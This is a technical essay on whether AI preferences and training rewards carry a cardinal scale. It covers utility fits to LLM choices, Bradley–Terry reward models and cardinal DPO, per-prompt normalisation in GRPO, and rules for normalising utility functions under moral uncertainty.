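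The result for altruism is the most secure because it compares tokens with tokens. The weight on the environment also depends on how many environmental units are treated as equal to one token. Abels and colleagues set this rate from the range of possible outcomes in each game, so some of the variation in that weight may come from the conversion. Still, the preferences were not arbitrary, since a utility model fitted to one game partly predicted choices in the others, and when language models were instructed what to value, the estimates broadly matched those instructions.

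Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit, and at least 88.9% in every combination.

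They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the prompts. Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

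Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to make an effort, to test whether they were already doing their best or the judges could not tell good work from bad. Texts written with this encouragement won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The stated consequence could also matter. When success would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor.

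The comparison with harmful outcomes suggests that the models may have tried equally hard for both versions of an outcome because both were worthwhile. This was true for three of the four kinds of outcome, since saving lives is good even when a model ranks it low. A more demanding test would compare a strongly preferred outcome with one the model ranked below "no change". The models may also have regarded the sponsor as fictional. Even so, we would normally expect a person who chose one cause over another in 95% of comparisons to try at least slightly harder for it, and the models showed no such effect.

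### What a good fit is evidence for

Defenders of the method can reply that the fitted utilities still reflect real preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a good fit indicates coherent preferences with an underlying order, since random answers would not follow one. An accuracy of 94.4% on held-out choices strongly supports this. Zhou and Ackerman also accept that the preferences are coherent, and deny only that they act as incentives. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts full of unrelated software code.

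But this kind of accuracy is evidence only for the order of the utilities. Suppose the fit gives three outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Changing these to 0, 1 and 10 leaves the predicted winner of every pair the same, so the accuracy is identical, even though the second gap is now nine times the first instead of equal to it. Predicted probabilities are more informative. With σ = 1 for every outcome, the original utilities imply that the third outcome beats the second 76% of the time, while the altered ones imply that it practically always does. A fit that predicts held-out probabilities correctly is therefore evidence for the ratios of gaps, provided that the noise has the assumed shape. This evidence is strongest for outcomes with similar utilities. Large gaps bring back Davidson and Marschak's problem of choices that never vary, so estimating them depends on adding up many small gaps.

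Success with held-out lotteries would support the ratios without that assumption about noise. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found is some evidence of this, but it would be more convincing if it were shown with errors expressed as fractions of the gap between each lottery's outcomes, and for lotteries whose outcomes are not sums of money.

The correlations across languages and wordings cannot show that the unit is stable. If every gap in a model's utilities doubled when the prompt changed from English to French, the correlation between the two sets would still be 1. Buchanan and Foster found such changes when they reworded their prompts, and had to measure κ separately to detect them.

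## Do the rewards used to train language models carry a cardinal scale?

Training a language model also uses rewards, which are numbers assigned to its answers. Some rewards come from a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Others come from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training combines the rewards from thousands of prompts, which makes sense only if a point of reward on one prompt is worth as much as a point on another.

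### What a reward model learns from choices

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model assigns a reward r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. Training adjusts these rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is the log-odds of choosing y over y′.

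Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect these odds, and those differences are in logits. Adding 100 to the reward for every answer to one prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

The free constant for each prompt is harmless, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove. They treat a language model as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, and assume that a developer's preferences between whole models obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some reward function then represents those preferences: the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected reward, summed over all prompts. Two reward functions r and r′ represent the same preferences exactly when

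r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0.

The constant b(x) can differ between prompts because every model has to answer every prompt and so gets the same constants, but the factor a has to be the same for all prompts.

Pairwise choices don't guarantee that rewards for different prompts share a scale. Choices reveal only the product of reward and inverse temperature, so if people's inverse temperature on prompt x is β(x), even a reward model trained on unlimited data would learn β(x)·r(x, y) plus a constant. Suppose two answers to one prompt differ by a spelling mistake, with a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 4, and two answers to another prompt differ by a wrong dosage, with a reward gap of 10 and β = 0.2. Both products are 2, so the reward model would assign the same gap to both pairs. The logit is a shared unit for the two prompts only if people's choices are equally noisy on both,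 which is unlikely here because most people can spot a spelling mistake but judging a dosage takes expertise.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of answers, so the data can't establish how often people would choose the better one. The size of the gap between their learned rewards then depends on how the network generalises from other pairs.

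Even the common factor a can affect training. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the original, to keep training from changing the model too much. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty, so with a fixed penalty, the factor determines how far the model moves from the original.

### Trade-offs between prompts

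Suppose a developer compares a revised model with the current one on two equally common prompts. The revised model's answer is worth $5 more on the first prompt and $1 less on the second. The revision is $4 ahead overall, but ordinal data show a tie, with one win and one loss. If it also lost $1 on a third equally common prompt, it would lose the comparison two to one while still being $3 ahead. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover these differences in value if people choose the better answer equally often on each prompt.

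Whitfill and Slocum consider datasets in which each record contains a prompt, two answers and a mark for the better one. They prove that no algorithm can use such data, however much there is, to find the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could reach.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their datasets are identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the model that is worse by their own priorities.

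The theorem would matter little in practice if training could produce a model that gives the best answer to every prompt, because no trade-offs would be needed. Whitfill and Slocum therefore tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore made trade-offs between prompts without any information about their importance.

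A defender of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that the theorem leaves out choice frequencies, which carry cardinal information if the noise is known. Whitfill and Slocum answer with a case like Davidson and Marschak's 6 cents and $5,000: nearly 100% of the time, people choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. They also argue that the dollar values people give are more peaked than the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. This second argument is weak because Bradley–Terry specifies the noise in choices between two given answers and doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to the next.

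The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. If the developer says whether correcting the dosage matters more than correcting the spelling, the answer is still ordinal, but it provides some of the missing information. Enough such choices, or choices between lotteries, could determine the common scale. So the theorem shows that developers need information about trade-offs between prompts, and asking people for numbers is one way to get it.

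### Asking people for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers to choose the better of two answers and to state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgments, and the labellers reported that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time for each example. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

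The labellers stated amounts but did not actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum rely on evidence from experimental economics that stated and paid amounts do not differ greatly. They also tried a version in which labellers gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and expressed the others as multiples of it. The dataset includes both the stated amounts and these multiples.

To train on these amounts, they replaced DPO's objective with a squared error, so that the language model learns to make the difference in implied reward between two answers equal to the stated amount. They call this method cardinal DPO (CDPO) and tested it in three experiments.

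The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The same labellers gave choices and amounts for each prompt. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO's choice was at least as good as the alternative 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO. These figures add up to more than 100% because labellers were sometimes indifferent. The amounts therefore helped to predict trade-offs that the labellers made separately, as a common scale should.

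A second experiment took its "true" preferences from an existing reward model. CDPO, which learned from the size of each reward difference, achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, which learned only from the sign. This shows that accurate sizes are useful, but the experiment did not test whether people can supply them.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data. On held-out examples, CDPO and DPO produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the examples by stated value, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did better on improvements that another language model classified as substantive (47.2% to 44.8%) and worse on stylistic ones (55.6% to 66.7%). So CDPO changed which prompts the model got right but barely increased the total. Reducing the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model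 to a tenth of the main setting increased CDPO's lead on value-weighted examples from 4 percentage points to 28.

### Is a dollar the same size everywhere?

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that a person's utility is the value of the answer plus the money they have left. Without this assumption, a stated value of $5 need not represent five times the improvement of a stated value of $1.

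For small amounts, the assumption introduces little error. Suppose a person has $50,000 and their utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Paying $5 lowers their utility 5.0002 times as much as paying $1. But paying $25,000 lowers it 6.6 times as much as paying $5,000, so at this scale the dollar ratio of 5 understates the difference. They also can't pay more than they have, however dangerous the bad advice is. Money is therefore least reliable as a unit for the most serious errors, which are the ones Whitfill and Slocum most want to identify. Adding up many small amounts can cause the same problem. A labeller who offers $1 for a better answer on each of 5,000 prompts may not be willing to pay $5,000 for all of them.

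Differences between people are harder to handle. On the same logarithmic assumption, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with $20,000 as to someone with $200,000. If a better answer would benefit both equally, and by a small amount, the poorer person might offer $1 for it and the richer person $10. Adding up the dollars would give the richer person's benefit ten times the weight of the poorer person's equal benefit.

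Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this objection by treating the preference as the developer's own, so that the labellers are helping to estimate one person's scale. But the labellers say what they would spend themselves, so their wealth can still affect the amounts. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by their result that multiplying the reward function by a constant changes nothing. However, that result requires the same factor for all prompts, and dividing by each labeller's standard deviation applies up to five different factors.

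Suppose one labeller sees medical questions and gives amounts with a standard deviation of $20, while another sees casual conversation and gives amounts with a standard deviation of $2. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation makes $20 on a medical question count the same as $2 on a casual one. This is right if the first labeller simply cares less about a dollar, but wrong if the medical questions matter more. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would make the first explanation more plausible. The training data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because only one labeller judged each example. Whitfill and Slocum do not separately measure how much each labeller values a dollar.

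Before training, they rescaled the amounts again to match the spread of rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. This kept the strength of the KL penalty comparable between the two methods. After both steps, a reward of 1 no longer represents any particular sum of money, and only the ratios between one labeller's amounts remain.

### Price judgments from a language model

Human labels are expensive, so some systems give a language model a written description of a person's preferences and ask it what that person would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such answers fit a single utility function measured in dollars.

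They asked two kinds of question. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, such as a flight, with no price shown. The other presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent. If the items have values U(x) and U(y) and prices p and q, the second answer should be

(U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p).

For example, suppose a model's answers value one flight at $350 and another at $500, and the flights cost $300 and $400. Buying the first would leave the person $50 better off and buying the second $100, so the second could cost $50 more and still match the first. If another answer from the model implies that the second would have to drop in price by $20 to match the first, the two results differ by $70, or 20% of the average price, and favor different flights.

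Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in this way, and also checked whether price changes added up. If the model puts the difference between A and C at $50, its answers for A to B and B to C should sum to $50. In a third test, they looked for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the answers, without assuming how features such as travel time affect value.

The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on flights, apartments and hotels, using nine descriptions of preferences. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times so that Ford and colleagues could separate random variation from lasting disagreement. For five of the models, no set of item values fitted the answers to within sampling error in any of the nine cases. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the nine.

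The typical error remaining after the best fit was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error despite failing the fewest tests, so the number of failures does not reliably indicate their size. Valuing items separately and comparing offers directly gave significantly different answers in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2–13%, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. Price changes added up better in most models, but for GPT-OSS 120B the average discrepancy grew from 8% of the price for two-step paths to 36% for sixteen-step paths.

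These tests also assume quasi-linear utility, so a consistent person could fail them. Suppose someone has a firm limit of $200 a night and would pay all of it for either of two hotels, which gives the hotels equal item values. If both hotels cost $150, that person might still pay an extra $50 for the better one. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such budgets. But a budget cannot easily explain the failures in general, because several of the descriptions express only mild trade-offs between price and quality.

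An assistant that relies on these judgments could book a different flight depending on how its developer phrased the question. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't say which phrasing is closer to what the person wants, or whether people would be more consistent. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers might fail a similar test. To check, the labellers would have to price the differences among three answers to the same prompt, and also value each answer separately.

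### A separate unit for every prompt

Even a reward with a good common scale can lose it during training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. GRPO then converts each answer's reward Rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

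and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the free constant b(x), which is harmless. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, separately for every prompt.

In the earlier example, suppose each prompt has a group of two answers, with rewards of 5 and 0 on the first prompt and 1 and 0 on the second. The standard deviations are 2.5 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1 on both prompts, and the $5 and $1 improvements are again treated as equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

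With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The table shows the advantages in a large group.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Success without division | Success with division | Failure with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.95 | 4.4 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −4.4 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which is 0.22 at a 5% pass rate and 0.5 at a 50% pass rate. The division therefore increases the harder prompt's weight relative to the other's by a factor of 2.3. A prompt with a 95% pass rate gains equally. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that training without the division raises the average pass rate, p. With the division, in the limit of large groups, training raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p),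 whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

The arcsine measure is not a positive affine transformation of p, so it can rank models differently than average accuracy does. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on one prompt from 5% to 10% and lowers it on another from 50% to 44%. Average accuracy falls, because the model gains 5 points and loses 6. But the arcsine measure rises by 0.19 on the first prompt and falls by 0.12 on the second, so the update is an improvement by GRPO's standard.

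Small groups weaken the effect. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At a 5% pass rate, this happens 66% of the time. Averaging Bay and Yearick's formula over groups of eight reduces the extra weight on the 5% prompt from 2.3 times to about 1.3 times. A lone success among eight also gets an advantage of 2.6 instead of 4.4, because the group's pass rate is 12.5% rather than 5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that groups with at least one success and one failure underestimate the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts in this way, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct the bias.

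### Should training keep the division?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO shouldn't divide advantages by a separate standard deviation for each question. Reinforcement learning often uses one standard deviation for a whole batch, which keeps a common unit. Using a separate one for each question weights questions differently for reasons unrelated to their importance, which Liu and colleagues call a "question-level difficulty bias". Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both the per-question standard deviation and GRPO's division by the length of each answer. It produced shorter incorrect answers, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

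Later comparisons suggest that the effect depends on the reward. On competition mathematics with pass/fail rewards, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the average accuracy of a single attempt was almost the same with the division (23.4%) as without it (23.5%). In a task about expressing uncertainty, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised results by an average of 0.06.

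Forecasting shows why the size of a reward can matter within a single prompt. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains forecasts of 80% and 90%. The Brier score penalises each forecast by the square of its error. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.03; if it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.17. On average, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.01. But the division keeps only the sign of the difference, and the 90% forecast comes out ahead four times out of five, so training encourages overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) found this pattern in a language model trained to forecast real events. The division made the probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores, but the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as before.

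The main argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation is that it helps training progress. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treat it as a way of adjusting the step size. They prove that where the standard deviation is small, the slope of the objective changes slowly, so training can safely take longer steps. This leads to faster convergence under certain assumptions, one of which is that training on one prompt doesn't interfere with training on another. That was roughly true at the start of their runs but not at the end.

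In a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics, dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, although the gap later narrowed. Using a single standard deviation for the whole batch worked less well, so the benefit came from scaling each prompt separately. In a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the methods' results were indistinguishable.

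*GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without that division, it did so 0% of the time, while accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. When developers add two rewards together, the rewards' relative sizes determine how training trades one goal off against the other, and changing how training rescales the total can stop it from achieving one of them.

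Ge and colleagues and Liu and colleagues can both be right about pass/fail rewards. If a model can eventually solve every problem, p and 2·arcsin(√p) reach their maximum together, and dividing by the standard deviation affects only how quickly training reaches that maximum. If improving on some problems makes the model worse at others, the division also affects the final result. Ge and colleagues propose a variant that keeps the longer steps but selects each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation. Prompts with small standard deviations then get larger updates but are selected less often, so on average a percentage point of accuracy counts equally on every prompt. This restores the common unit the developer chose by giving every correct answer a reward of 1, whether the question was about arithmetic or a dosage.

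## How can several utility scales be normalised so that they can be added?

A developer who gives every correct answer a reward of 1 decides alone how rewards on different prompts compare. Nobody has the same authority to decide how the utilities of two agents compare, or how to compare two rival accounts of what one agent should value. Yet the usual advice in both cases is to add. Most applied welfare analysis adds people's utilities and cites Harsanyi's theorem as the justification, as Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) note in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. For a single agent, many philosophers who write about moral uncertainty recommend scoring each option on every moral theory, weighting the scores by the probability that each theory is right, and choosing the option with the highest total.

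The total w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ has no definite meaning until the units of u₁ and u₂ are fixed relative to each other, because multiplying u₂ by 10 can change which option has the highest total.

The way we normalise two utility scales can determine which one dominates their sum. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) consider someone who is unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism, which values the sum of well-being, or average utilitarianism, which values well-being per person. If we scale the theories to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are billions of times larger on the total view. The total view then decides almost every choice, even if the person thinks it very unlikely to be right. If we scale them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view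 decides almost every choice.

### What has to be comparable

Adding is only one way to combine utilities, and other ways need other kinds of comparison. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) sets out the classes of comparability that economists use. It requires a rule for ranking options that works for any utilities, respects unanimous preferences, treats all agents alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of some options depends only on their own utilities. With at least three options, the class of comparability determines which rules meet these requirements.

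| Comparability | Freedom left in the scales | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent's zero and unit can change separately | None |
| Unit | Zeros can change separately, units only together | Sum |
| Level | One increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Lowest utility; highest utility |
| Full | One positive affine transformation, the same for everyone | Sum; lowest; highest |
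| Ratio-scale | One change of unit, the same for everyone | All of these; sums of powers; sum of logarithms |

Suppose option P gives Ann a utility of 5 and Bob 1, while option Q gives Ann 3 and Bob 2.5. The sum favours P by 6 to 5.5. Adding 10 to both of Bob's utilities doesn't change the difference, but multiplying them by 5 makes the sum favour Q by 15.5 to 10. A rule that considers only the worse-off person favours Q, because the lowest utility is 2.5 under Q and 1 under P. If we add 10 to Bob's utilities, the rule favours P, because Ann is now the worse off under both options and does better under P. The product of the utilities, which ranks options exactly as the sum of their logarithms does, favours Q by 7.5 to 5. If we add 10 to everyone's utilities, it favours P by 165 to 162.5. The sum therefore requires a common unit, the worse-off rule requires utility levels that can be compared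 between people, and the product requires a meaningful zero.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities belong in the table's first row, where no rule can meet all the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Adding them requires either an outside comparison between the scales or giving up one of those conditions. The rules below give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. They set each scale's unit by the spread of its utilities over all the available options, so an option that nobody would choose can affect the result.

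### The rules

Stuart Armstrong describes several rules for normalising utility functions in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work he did with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Each rule divides a utility function by some measure of its spread. The functions' zero points don't need to match, because adding a constant to a function changes every option's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

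- **Min–max** divides by the gap between the best and the worst option, so that every function has a range of 1. Economists call the sum of utilities scaled this way relative utilitarianism.
- **Mean–max** divides by the gap between the best option and the average.
- **Variance** normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so that every function has a variance of 1.
- **Mean-difference** normalisation divides by the average gap, ignoring sign, between two options drawn at random.

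Armstrong preferred mean–max normalisation. The mean is the utility an agent can expect if it acts at random, and the maximum is what it can expect if it does its best. He regards moving from one to the other as an agent's job. He later came to doubt the use of random action as the baseline. If an agent acts by typing, random typing is more likely to produce a short command than a long one, so what counts as "random" depends on how a programmer labels the options. Random action also includes things that nobody would sensibly do.

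In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) he therefore replaced the random policy with a random dictator, which draws one of the utility functions according to their probabilities and follows the policy that is best for it. Each function is then divided by

Uᵢ(best policy for Uᵢ) − Uᵢ(random dictator).

All five rules assume that each function is already cardinal. Some moral theories may supply only a ranking, and numbering the ranks doesn't make them cardinal. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives an example with three options: donating $5,000 to a malaria charity, donating $4,999, and bombing a school. Numbering these 3, 2 and 1 would make the gap between the two donations as large as the gap between donating $4,999 and bombing the school.

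### Four options and three answers

Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to two accounts of what its user wants. The accounts give four options the utilities U₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and U₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0). The equal weights cancel when the options are compared, so the divisors used to normalise the two scales determine which options rank highest.

| Rule | Divisor for U₁ | Divisor for U₂ | Totals for the four options | Choice |
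|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Tie between the first three |
| Mean–max | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.33, 2, 2, 0 | Second or third |
| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 2.31, 2, 2, 0 | First |
| Mean difference | 0.375 | 0.5 | 2.67, 2, 2, 0 | First |
| Random dictator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | Tie between the first three |

U₁ has one good option and U₂ has two. U₁'s good option is further above its average than U₂'s are, so mean–max normalisation divides U₁ by a larger number and gives it less weight. But three of U₁'s four values are identical, so its standard deviation is smaller than U₂'s, and variance normalisation gives it more weight.

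### Testing the rules

In this example the third option is a copy of the second on both utility functions, and might be the same proposal listed twice. If we delete it, U₁ becomes (1, 0, 0) and U₂ becomes (0, 1, 0). These are mirror images, so every rule ties the first two options. The copy alone therefore made variance normalisation choose the first option and mean–max choose the second or third. Min–max is unaffected because a copy can't change the best or worst value, and the random dictator is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the number of options. Defenders of the other rules can restore the tie by giving each option a weight and splitting the second option's weight between the two copies, but somebody then has to decide which options count as copies.

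A second test replaces a utility function by its negative. It seems fair that wanting an outcome and wanting to avoid it should count equally. Min–max, variance and mean difference pass, since negating a function doesn't change its spread. Mean–max fails because its divisor is 0.75 for U₁ but only 0.25 for −U₁, which has a best value of 0 and an average of −0.25. Someone who wants to avoid the first option therefore counts three times as much as someone who wants it.

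The random dictator fails this test too. If we pair −U₁ with U₂, every policy that is best for U₂ is also best for −U₁, so the divisor for −U₁ is 0 and its weight is infinite. Armstrong doesn't think this does much harm. A zero divisor means that the best policies for all the other functions are also best for this one, so the agent can consider only the policies that are best for this function and use the others to choose among them.

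Armstrong's third test concerns information that is irrelevant to both utility functions. Suppose the assistant will learn whether it is in world A or world B, each with probability 1/2, and then choose between two actions. In A the actions score 1 and 0 on a function U and are equal on V. In B they score 1 and 0 on V and are equal on U. There are four policies, and the standard deviation of expected utility across them is 0.25 for both functions. Now suppose that in B, but not in A, the assistant also sees whether a distant star looks reddish or bluish. It could act differently for each colour, which makes eight policies. Many of these choose the better action for one colour and the worse action for the other, so the standard deviation of V falls to 0.18. Variance normalisation then raises the weight of V by 41%, and mean-difference normalisation raises it by 33%. The best, worst and average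 values of V don't change, so min–max and mean–max pass. If the star were visible in both worlds, both standard deviations would shrink by the same factor and the relative weights wouldn't change. The problem arises when an agent can observe an irrelevant detail in some situations but not in others, and most details are of this kind.

No rule passes the last test, resistance to lying. Suppose Ann's utilities for four options are (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and Bob's are (0.3, 0.7, 1, 0). Under min–max the totals are 1.3, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the second option wins as a compromise. If Ann reports 0.4 for it instead of 0.8, its total drops to 1.1 and her favourite wins. The same lie works under mean–max, variance and mean difference. Under the random-dictator rule, as a commenter pointed out, an agent might lower the others' weights by naming as its favourite an option that is slightly worse for itself and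 much worse for them. Armstrong states that every rule sometimes rewards a lie if it never picks an option worse for everyone and doesn't simply obey one party. He adds that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists lying when the liar doesn't know the other utility functions, though Armstrong says he did not fully understand the argument.

| Rule | Treats U and −U alike | Ignores clones | Ignores irrelevant information | Never rewards a lie |
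|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean–max | No | No | Yes | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random dictator | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Armstrong concluded, with some surprise, that min–max has the best formal properties although it is the crudest of the rules.

### What is wrong with min–max

The drawback of min–max is that it uses only the highest and lowest values on each scale. Suppose we add a fifth option to the assistant's list, worth 0 on U₁ and −9 on U₂, which nobody would choose. The range of U₂ is now 10, so after normalisation its good options are worth only 0.1 more than the fourth option, and the first option wins outright. A possible disaster on one account of the user's wishes has reduced that account's influence on every ordinary decision. Armstrong had a related worry that attention to the worst case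 seems to make extortion possible. One commenter objected that under min–max our behaviour depends on "extremely countefractual counterfactuals".

MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with a moral example. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Min–max makes the gap between "permissible" and "forbidden" equal to the whole utilitarian range. Saving her family of five is worth about 1/4,000,000,000 of that range, so under min–max she must tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

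Min–max normalisation favours theories that sort options into two groups, because nearly all their options lie at an extreme. Variance normalisation can reverse this. Suppose there are 1,000 options. An absolutist theory scores half of them 0 and half 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another theory scores 998 of them 0, one of them 1 and one −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. After min–max normalisation, the gap between the absolutist theory's two groups is twice the gap between the second theory's best option and one it scored 0, but after variance normalisation the second gap is about 11 times the first.

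### The argument for equal say

Economists had long suspected that any choice between such rules is arbitrary. Sen remarked in 1970 that setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all utilities to 1 looks as fair as setting the worst to 0 and the best to 1. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can judge the rules by a principle of "equal say", under which theories that a person is equally confident in should have equal influence on what that person does. They make the principle precise in two ways.

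The first treats a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. A function that gives every option the same value a has no influence on any choice. The distance of a function from the nearest such point can therefore measure its influence. For a function with values p₁, …, pₙ, the squared distance is

(p₁ − a)² + … + (pₙ − a)²,

which is smallest when a is the mean of the values. It then equals n times the variance. For a fixed number of options, functions at equal distances have equal variances, and only variance normalisation gives them equal say.

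This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. If we instead sum the absolute differences |pᵢ − a|, the best a is the median, and the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If we use only the largest difference, the best a is halfway between the extremes, and the argument supports min–max. MacAskill and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they accept that this is not decisive.

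Their second argument comes from the theory of voting. A person scores options using a mixture of theories about which we know nothing, then adds a tiny amount of confidence in one more theory, T. This changes the choice between options A and B only if their scores were almost tied. The chance of a change is proportional to the gap between A and B according to T, since a larger gap can overturn a larger lead. Averaged over all pairs of options, the chance that T changes the outcome is therefore proportional to T's mean difference, so giving every theory the same chance requires mean-difference normalisation.

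But a change also matters more on T's own scale when the gap is larger. If one gap is twice another, T is twice as likely to change that choice, and the change is worth twice as much on T's scale, so the expected gain is four times as large. The average squared gap between two options drawn at random is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. MacAskill and colleagues consider expected gain the more natural measure of voting power. They tentatively conclude that equalising variance is the best rule because it is the only one that both arguments can support.

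### Objections to equal say

The voting argument is the better of the two because it rests on a claim about what influence is, rather than on a choice of geometry. It still requires a probability that each option will turn up, and these probabilities determine the variance. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. This prior is at best a brute fact about the person's psychology. A designer would have to supply one for an AI system, and would also have to decide which options are copies.

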